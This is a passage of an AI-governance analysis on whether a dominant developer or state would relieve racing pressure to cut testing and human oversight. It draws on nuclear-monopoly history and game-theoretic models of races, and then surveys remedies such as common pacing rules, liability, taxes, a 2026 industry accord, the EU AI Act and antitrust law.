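A better test would compare every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023. For each one, researchers would need to know how long after training the developer released it, how many hours people spent checking it, and how far it led its nearest rival. The index roughly measures the lead, but developers would have to publish the other two figures.

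## Whether a dominant state escapes rivalry

A developer that had beaten every domestic competitor would still face foreign ones. If a government merged its country's AI companies into a single project, the companies would stop racing each other, but the project might race one run by another government. The pressure to cut testing and human checks would then fall on states instead of companies. Any relief would depend on one country getting so far ahead that it could slow down without losing its lead.

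### The healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for such a lead in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Along the way, developers may have to pause for perhaps six months to make sure they can control what they have built. A country two months ahead would lose its lead during such a pause, while a country two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead.

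Aschenbrenner wants a US-led alliance of democracies to keep this lead and use it to impose safety rules on everyone else. His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb, and backed the bargain with military power. He thinks a treaty between near-equals would fail because either side could break it and win before the other caught up.

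Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar argument. It warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies in both countries would release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls on chip exports, and measures to stop Chinese developers from copying American models, could secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from these measures. Others have promoted the race too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

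A national lead also does little to relieve the pressure on a company whose closest rival is in the same country. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model applies only while no competitor will soon have a similar one. If China were two years behind but OpenAI were only seven weeks behind, Anthropic would be free to go ahead. American developers could use a national lead to be more cautious only if they slowed down together, either because one body controlled them all or because a rule bound them all.

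The current American lead would not leave much time for caution either. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, so Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead.

### Why a merger might not lengthen the lead

Hadshar and Davidson, in their Forethought note on merging western AI projects, agree that the United States has less reason to race China when its lead is longer, so going faster now could let it go more slowly later. A merged project could pool its members' computing power, which ought to speed it up.

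But China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do it more efficiently. An American government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and it might produce fewer new ideas because it would have fewer independent teams. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Theft could remove the lead. Hadshar and Davidson expect one project to be harder to steal from than several, because it would have fewer systems to defend and the best government security. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China would try harder and perhaps sooner. If the lead is seven months and there is a 10% chance that China steals the leading model and draws level, the expected lead is 6.3 months (0.9 × 7). If a merger adds five months, China's response removes three, and the chance of theft rises to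 30%, the expected lead is still 6.3 months (0.7 × 9).

Even if the lead did grow, the government might find it harder to use that lead to pause development. Leaders who had merged the industry to beat China would have to explain to voters and generals why they were now stopping. Hadshar and Davidson think this could make a pause less likely when it mattered most. Their best guess, held with little confidence, is that a merger would intensify the race with China.

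### Sabotage

A rival that cannot catch up might try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival would have reason to act whether it expected the project to succeed, which would let the winner dictate terms to everyone, or expected the developers to lose control of the AI, which would endanger every country.

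Aschenbrenner's argument makes this problem worse. He says that a lead of a few months might be enough to disable another country's nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believed that, they would have little reason to wait quietly through a six-month safety pause. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the risks of a race, and consider it most plausible when the leader cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. They also doubt that being first would bring complete domination. If they are right, losing is less terrible than the advocates of racing suppose, and both sides have less reason to hurry.

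The historical precedents in *Superintelligence Strategy* are too weak to support the argument. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the stronger side would have been attacking the weaker, and neither attack happened. A country trying to stop an American AI project would be attacking a stronger state that could retaliate. Cyberattacks that are hard to trace might reduce the risk of retaliation, but nobody knows whether they could delay a well-defended project by weeks or years. A long delay would shorten the project's lead, which was supposed to give it time to be cautious.

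### How large the gap should be

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that when neither state has a lead, the prospect of a shared catastrophe does not restrain them once a race is under way. Suppose that whichever state deploys its AI first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs both states *D*, and otherwise wins a prize worth 10. The first to deploy expects 8 − 0.2*D*, and the other expects −0.2*D*. Deploying first is better by 8 however large *D* is, because the state that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe when its rival deploys.

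A long lead changes this calculation, and this is the best theoretical support for Aschenbrenner's view. If the rival cannot deploy for two years, the leader can use one of those years to reduce the danger from 20% to 5%. Waiting is then worth 9.5 − 0.05*D*, which is more than 8 − 0.2*D* for any *D*, and the advantage grows with the size of the catastrophe.

Tan's argument assumes that the rival will deploy if it can, but whether it does may depend on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines this with a model in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying can win the contest, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing. A disaster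 reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the contest reduces the loser's utility by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the enmity between the states.

A simplified calculation shows how the gap affects the risk of disaster. Suppose an attempt with the basic version settles the contest 20% of the time, through victory or disaster. A state that has just learned to build this version causes a disaster in 11% of attempts, while a more experienced state causes one in 1%.

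If two experienced states are level and both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so each expects to lose *e*/2. If one deploys the basic version, it risks a 1% chance of disaster and avoids that expected loss in 20% of cases. It gains if 0.2 × *e*/2 is more than 0.01, which means *e* is above 0.1. An inexperienced laggard that is sure to lose if it waits gains from deploying if 0.2 × *e* is more than 0.11, which means *e* is above 0.55.

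| Enmity | Two experienced, level states | Laggard sure to lose by waiting | Safer situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Wait | Waits | No difference |
| 0.1 to 0.55 | Deploy, at 1% danger | Waits | A gap |
| Above 0.55 | Deploy, at 1% danger | Deploys, at 11% danger | Level states |

Stafford and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in their full model under certain conditions, and find it in numerical calculations under many others. A capable but frustrated laggard gambles, and the leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard in the simplified example is instead so far behind that its attempts can cause a disaster but never win, those attempts settle the contest only 11% of the time. The laggard then always waits, because *e* is below 1 and so 0.11*e* is less than 0.11. A lead is therefore safest when enmity is moderate or the gap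 is very large.

This is a problem for the healthy-lead argument, whose advocates describe defeat by China as a threat to the survival of free societies. If China's leaders see an American victory as a comparable threat, enmity is near its maximum. A lead of one or two years could then leave China in the dangerous position, far enough behind to expect defeat but still capable enough to gamble.

The size of the gap may also determine whether the two sides can agree to stop. In a draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research, much like the nuclear bargain that Aschenbrenner admires. They find that when the prize is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

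*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a weapon somewhat safer can persuade states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. In one example with low enmity, neither state uses its newest version if each attempt carries a 21% risk of disaster, but both use it at every stage if the risk is 16%. Stafford and colleagues apply this to weapons that choose targets without human approval. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous ones for fear of terrible mistakes, and partial safety improvements could remove that fear while much of the danger remained.

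### What states know about each other

A lead reassures a government only if the government knows it is ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong and colleagues' race model by letting luck affect the result. Luck matters less the more "decisive" the race is. If two states are level and one gives up a tenth of the possible precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% at a decisiveness of 1, to 73% at 10 and to 99% at 50. States therefore usually take more risks in more decisive races.

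States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that openness could make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this holds only when the race is highly decisive, with decisiveness above about 6 in their main example. In less decisive races, openness is safer than leaving each state to guess its rival's strength. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. In that case, a dominant state's own caution would not be enough to protect everyone.

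Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

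A state that knows it is ahead may still try to extend its lead. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles, so most of the build-up came after it knew that it was ahead by ten to one. Orders already placed, pressure from the armed forces and fear that the Soviet Union would catch up may all have contributed.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case of a dominant state with a dangerous new technology is the United States between 1945, when it built the first atomic bombs, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. The Americans began the work because they feared a German bomb, but they continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested their first bomb in July. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), criticises the scientists for going ahead with the test once Germany was no longer a threat, despite a remote risk that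 it would ignite the atmosphere. The United States was still at war with Japan and did not yet feel secure, but its original reason for haste had gone.

During the monopoly, American leaders kept unusually tight human control over the bomb. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his express authority. A 1946 law put atomic energy under a civilian commission, which kept the bombs out of military custody. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the armed forces asked for custody and Truman refused. He also rejected preventive war.

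This control loosened after the monopoly ended, and the armed forces gradually received custody of the weapons in the 1950s. As Stafford and colleagues recount, President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him, although he knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". He wanted a faster response, but delegating this authority weakened the check on the decision to start a nuclear war.

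This sequence is evidence that a lead can protect human oversight, but the American arsenal also grew and became quicker to use. According to declassified government figures, the United States had 13 warheads in 1947, 170 in 1949 and more than 18,000 by 1960. One person can more easily supervise 13 bombs that take days to assemble than thousands of weapons ready for use. Rivalry also did not always weaken control. In 1962, at the height of the Cold War, President Kennedy ordered locks that required a secret code for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

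Truman's restraint may also have been partly due to American weakness. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that dropping every bomb in the current war plan on Soviet cities would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender, and the Soviet army could still have overrun much of western Europe. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not bring the complete domination that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence. A leading state that could disarm everyone else might behave differently.

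The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from competing. Stalin greatly expanded his programme after Hiroshima, and spies supplied the design that his scientists copied for their first bomb. The programme moved dangerously fast. The plutonium plant at Mayak exposed many workers to heavy radiation and, from 1949, poured radioactive waste into a river that supplied nearby villages. Haste was not the only cause, since the Soviet state neglected safety in other industries too, but its behaviour matches that of a capable laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

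In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, but only after a system of inspection and punishment was in force. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their weapons first. The offer failed, and each side could reasonably suspect that accepting the other's terms would leave it behind.

In July 1949 American intelligence thought a Soviet bomb would most probably arrive in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Truman responded in January 1950 by deciding to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, although several of his scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme. The United States thus entered another race after losing a lead it had held for four years, much longer than any lead in AI so far.

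### What secure rulers do with new technology

The ruler of a state that dominates abroad may still be insecure at home, and may welcome AI for domestic reasons. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask why some governments blocked technologies that would have made their countries richer. Their answer resembles Arrow's replacement effect, except that the incumbent risks losing political power instead of profit. A new technology gives the ruler more to tax, but it can also disturb the arrangements that keep him in power.

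Suppose ruling is worth 100 to a ruler without the new technology and 120 with it. The technology matters most to a ruler whose advantage over challengers is valuable but easily lost.

| Ruler | Chance of keeping power without it | Chance with it | Expected value without it | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 99% | 99% | 99 | 119 |
| Threatened but still dominant | 80% | 60% | 80 | 72 |
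| Strongly contested | 50% | 50% | 50 | 60 |

Rulers adopt the technology when they are secure, because they have nothing to fear from it, or when their power is strongly contested, because they have no special advantage to lose. Only rulers between these extremes block it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this explains why the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industry in the 19th century while those of Britain and Germany allowed it. Emperor Francis I of Austria, for example, opposed a railway because he feared it would bring revolution.

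This is discouraging for the hope that dominance preserves human oversight. A secure ruler who could replace officials with AI would save money at no political risk. Even the threatened ruler might want to replace them with AI that obeys him, because officials could refuse his orders or support a challenger. If AI raised his chance of keeping power from 80% to 90%, the expected value of adopting it would be 108, compared with 80 without it. He would have reason to block it if he thought a company, a general or a minister could use it against him. In that case, human officials might keep their jobs longest under a ruler who was neither secure nor strongly contested.

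Acemoglu and Robinson also find that a foreign threat makes rulers less likely to block innovation, because a backward country may lose a war. Russia began building railways in earnest after its defeat in the Crimean War. A state without foreign rivals escapes this pressure. This supports the claim that dominance permits restraint, but only for a ruler who already has some reason to dislike the technology.

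### When rivalry made people useful

Rivalry between states has also given rulers reasons to look after their people. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Persson and Rouzet, 2019) found, in European countries over about 150 years and a wider group of countries after the Second World War, that governments invested more in education when they faced military threats, and that democracies responded more strongly. France, for example, made primary schooling free and compulsory in the early 1880s, about a decade after Prussia defeated it. An army needed soldiers who could read instructions and felt loyal to the state.

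Taxes on the rich followed a similar pattern. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments raised these taxes most when they mobilised large armies. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. They argue that when the state conscripted ordinary people while the rich stayed at home and profited from the war, people thought it was fair for the rich to pay more.

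A country without rivals would lose these reasons to invest in its citizens. On this evidence, dominance could reduce people's influence even if it relieved the pressure to remove human oversight. The wars themselves killed tens of millions of people, so better schools are not a good reason to want rivalry.

But rivalry had these effects because states needed large numbers of people. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a country's power, which once depended on wealth and population, may come to depend on how many advanced AI chips it has. A government preparing for war would then have more reason to spend on data centres than on primary schools. Scheve and Stasavage think that military technology has already begun to change the politics of tax, because countries that fight with missiles and small professional armies do not ask most citizens for a sacrifice that the rich would have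 to match.

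## Whether the pressure can be relieved without a single controller

The case for a single developer or a dominant state is weaker if other measures can relieve the pressure on competitors just as well. Rules, liability and taxes could do this while leaving the competitors in place, by reducing the reward for being first, making developers pay for more of the harm they cause, or making it expensive to drop human checks.

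### A limit that binds everyone

Under a common rule, all the labs in Gan's model put the same share of their computing power into capability research, so they finish at the same time. Going faster then does not improve any lab's chance of winning the prize, and whoever sets the share has to consider the whole danger, not just one lab's part of it.

Policy could also remove only the prize for speed, or only the harm each lab imposes on others. In the table, the research shares and lengths are for the scenario in which racing brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the last column starts from a 25% chance.

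| What policy removes | Computing power in capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if racing brings 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| The prize for being first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | about 10% |
| The harm left to others | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% | about 8% |
| Both, through a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 4% |

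According to approximate figures derived from Gan's formulas and percentages, removing the prize does much more good than making labs bear the harm they cause if AI is as dangerous as the main scenario assumes, but slightly less good if the danger is lower. Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely therefore has more reason to favour liability over attempts to shrink the prize.

A share of 0.06% would nearly halt capability research, leaving it about one chip in 1,700. This rule maximizes the labs' combined payoff, which doesn't include the effect on customers, who would wait four more years for better AI. If the rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best share would be 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%. A one-year delay would achieve about two fifths of the reduction possible without that limit.

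### When one developer slows down

One lab holding back alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, because they still compete with each other for the prize. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

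Rivals may speed up when one lab slows down a little. In Gan's model with three labs, this happens if the prize is less than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. A voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to the common share would not last, because each could gain by breaking it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. But the commitment has to be hard to abandon. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model, for example, lapses if the company loses its lead, so rivals have little reason to count on it.

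They also see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is working on something similar. But a public project would also add a competitor, and in the same model spreading resources over more competitors makes the race more dangerous. The project's caution would have to outweigh that effect. If a government founded the project mainly to beat another country, it would probably make the race worse.

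### Shrinking the prize

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, this would have the same effect as a common rule. All the labs would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make every lab's systems more powerful, so a lab deciding whether to go faster would have to weigh the danger from all those systems.

Real releases fall short of this in several ways:

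- Labs publish late. In Gan's scenario, a lag of three months would multiply the publisher's odds of winning the prize against a rival by about 1.25.
- Labs keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

Gan also assumes the danger comes from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. But publication would also help people who want to misuse AI, so its effect on safety could be much worse than in the model.

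Labs could instead keep their findings and pledge to give away part of the prize, as in the pledge that Bova and colleagues studied. If the winner in Gan's scenario gave away two thirds of the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. That is a larger drop than one lab's restraint achieves, but labs would have to promise enormous sums, and a court would have to be able to enforce the promise against what might by then be the most powerful company in the world.

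### Making developers pay for harm

Choi and colleagues' condition for releasing a system at the right time also determines how much the developer should have to pay if the system is unsafe. The right liability is

*D*/(1 + *C*)

where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit to buyers beyond the price they pay, as a multiple of the developer's profit. Suppose that a safe system would earn its developer €1 billion and bring buyers another €0.5 billion, while an unsafe one would do €30 billion of harm. The right liability is then €20 billion.

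If the developer can only release the system now or never, releasing it is good for society as long as the chance that it is unsafe is below 4.8%. With a liability of €20 billion, the developer uses the same threshold. If it had to pay the full €30 billion, it would release only if the risk were below 3.2%, and society would lose some useful systems. If it could pay only €5 billion because that was all it owned, it would release at any risk below 16.7%.

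Even the right liability does not always stop two rivals from releasing too early. Suppose each firm's system has a 6% chance of being unsafe, and a year of testing would show for certain whether it is. The systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. A firm that releases now has a 94% chance of earning €1 billion and a 6% chance of paying €20 billion, an expected loss of €0.26 billion. But if the first to release keeps 90% of the following year's market instead of half, its head start is worth about €0.38 billion, which is more than the expected loss. Both firms therefore release now, although together they would earn more by waiting. If the first to release kept only 60% of the market, the head start would be worth €0.09 billion and both would wait.

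Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the advantage of being first as well as setting the right liability. Public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would give customers an alternative to the leader. Giving academics more computing power and data could make AI systems less alike, which would also weaken the race. Choi and colleagues think regulators may have to control releases directly where these measures are not enough.

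Tan argues that well-designed liability can help even if the developer could never pay for a whole catastrophe, because smaller accidents and catastrophes come from the same failure to align the system. A developer can't tell in advance how bad a failure would be, so the threat of damages it could pay also deters it from releasing systems that might do far more harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that two firms can more easily sustain a slower pace if they bear any of society's losses.

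### Taxing what competition encourages

A tax can make competing firms as restrained as a monopolist. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model of automation, each of *N* firms ignores the sales that its layoffs cost its rivals. The tax that corrects this, for each automated task, is

*l*(1 − 1/*N*)

where *l* is the loss of sales from automating one task. In the earlier example, *l* was 0.35 and five firms automated 63% of their tasks when AI cost 0.30 per task. The right tax is then 0.28, and it reduces automation to 35%, exactly the monopolist's share.

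The firms could not achieve this by agreement. If four of the five acted together, they would automate 42% of their tasks, the fifth would still automate 63%, and each of the four would gain by breaking the agreement. Rivals also cannot see how much a firm has automated, but a tax authority can demand payroll records and audit what firms buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax would help a lot.

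Their tax concerns jobs, but a similar charge could protect human oversight. In the worked market, a charge of slightly more than 10 on each unapproved unit would let competing firms keep their approvers. With better tools, the charge would still be needed but could be smaller. If approval cost 2 a unit, a charge just above 2 would be enough, and firms would gain less by evading it.

A firm could avoid the charge by paying someone to approve all of the AI's output without reading it, which is hard to tell from careful review. Inspectors could plant errors in the output, as Yin and colleagues proposed for employers, and charge firms whose reviewers miss too many.

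*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies a similar idea to developers. A broker would arrange for labs to share computing power and data, and charge them a fee matching the extra risk of catastrophe from their faster progress. Labs that bypassed the broker would lose access to future deals. The scheme works only if direct deals between labs are hard to arrange and check, and if it starts before progress becomes too fast. The fees could not repair a catastrophe, so they protect people only if they change what the labs do.

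### The Accord and the proposals on pacing

On 29 September 2026, the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team make sure these controls work, hire an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

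Gan expects the Accord not to slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. The audits might push labs to do more safety research, but in the model, labs use part of the extra safety to speed up. If every racing lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, it would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety research under a common rule, the probability would be 4%. Turning the Accord into law would make its audits compulsory but would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

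The Accord may do more for human oversight than for speed. It gives auditors and board members a formal role in checking what developers do, and Gan's model does not measure how effective those checks might be. But the companies do not have to publish the results, so outsiders may not learn whether the auditors or board members found a problem, or whether anyone acted on it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

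A company can admit evaluators by itself because they need not slow it down much. Only a coordinated limit on pace would affect the incentive in Gan's model, and the Accord signed two weeks later did not include one. The evaluators could still help make such a limit enforceable, since nobody can enforce one without knowing what the labs are doing.

### Laws that require human oversight

A law that requires human approval is a common rule for firms that use AI. In the worked example, if every firm in the market must pay for approval, no firm loses customers by keeping its checks. Buyers pay 10 more than they would for unapproved units, but 25 less than they would pay a monopolist that kept approval.

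The European Union's AI Act comes closest to this. An amendment reported by *The National Law Review* in July 2026 postponed the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems, in Articles 14 and 26, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Before the amendment passed, Choi and colleagues cited the proposed delay as a sign that international competition makes such rules hard to introduce.

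The Act protects oversight only in the uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Reviewing ordinary software is not one of them, so the company whose engineers could no longer keep up with AI-written code would probably have no duties under these articles. The Act also mostly doesn't specify how much time a person must spend on each decision, so firms could still compete by cutting that time. It is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it.

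### What competition law allows

Developers that did not want to wait for a law would have to agree on a limit among themselves. American courts automatically condemn agreements to fix prices, but they judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this test to qualifying research ventures and work on standards. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the meetings planned under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

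Under antitrust law, an agreement on how to test for dangerous abilities is easier to defend than an agreement to develop AI more slowly. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down would be making a very similar argument. They can more safely ask the government to impose the limit, since American law generally protects joint lobbying.

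European law could exempt such an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and does not eliminate competition. Common safety tests could meet these conditions. A delay of several years by all the leading developers would be much harder to justify, because the lower risk would have to benefit consumers enough to make up for the wait.

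Legal suspicion of agreements between rivals is justified. In the worked market, firms that met to agree on human approval could also agree on a price of 75. They would then share a monopolist's profit, and buyers would get half as many units. Rivals can also agree to weaken a safeguard. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had used technical meetings to avoid competing to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. If a public authority sets the limit itself, companies have fewer occasions to make such bargains.

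### Who would enforce the limit

Every common rule needs monitoring, because a lab gains more by cheating when its rivals comply. If three of Gan's labs are limited to using 0.06% of their chips for capability research and one secretly uses 0.33%, it finishes about 14 months before the others, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to about 59%. To catch it, an inspector would have to notice that it was using 33 chips in every 10,000 for this research instead of 6.

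A looser limit would be easier to check but would achieve less. Capping all three labs at 10% would leave the probability of catastrophe at 52%, compared with 40% under a 5% cap. Inspection may also become less reliable when it matters most. Tan finds that verifying AI research slows the race while labs are developing their systems but makes it less stable near the end, when one lab may be able to break away from the others.

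Foreign rivals are a harder problem. American labs lead Chinese ones by an average of seven months, so a rule that slowed only American labs by a year would more than erase their lead. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU, so European firms do not lose their home market to rivals without human oversight. But a European firm serving customers elsewhere could face a cost of 50 while a foreign rival paid 40. Choi and colleagues conclude that avoiding a global race may require the United States and China to cooperate, as the Americans and Soviets did over nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

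An authority able to stop any developer would hold a lot of power. It could protect a favoured company by stopping its rivals, creating the single controller that the rule was meant to make unnecessary. But stopping a system takes less power than building and running one, and several bodies can share enforcement. A parliament can set the limit, an agency can inspect the labs, and courts can hear appeals. The developers would also remain separate companies, with the money and expertise to challenge an unfair decision.

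This division would be harder to achieve between countries. An international inspectorate could report that the United States or China had broken a limit, but stopping either one would require other states willing to cut off its chip supply or use force. Any states strong enough to succeed could also dictate who develops AI.
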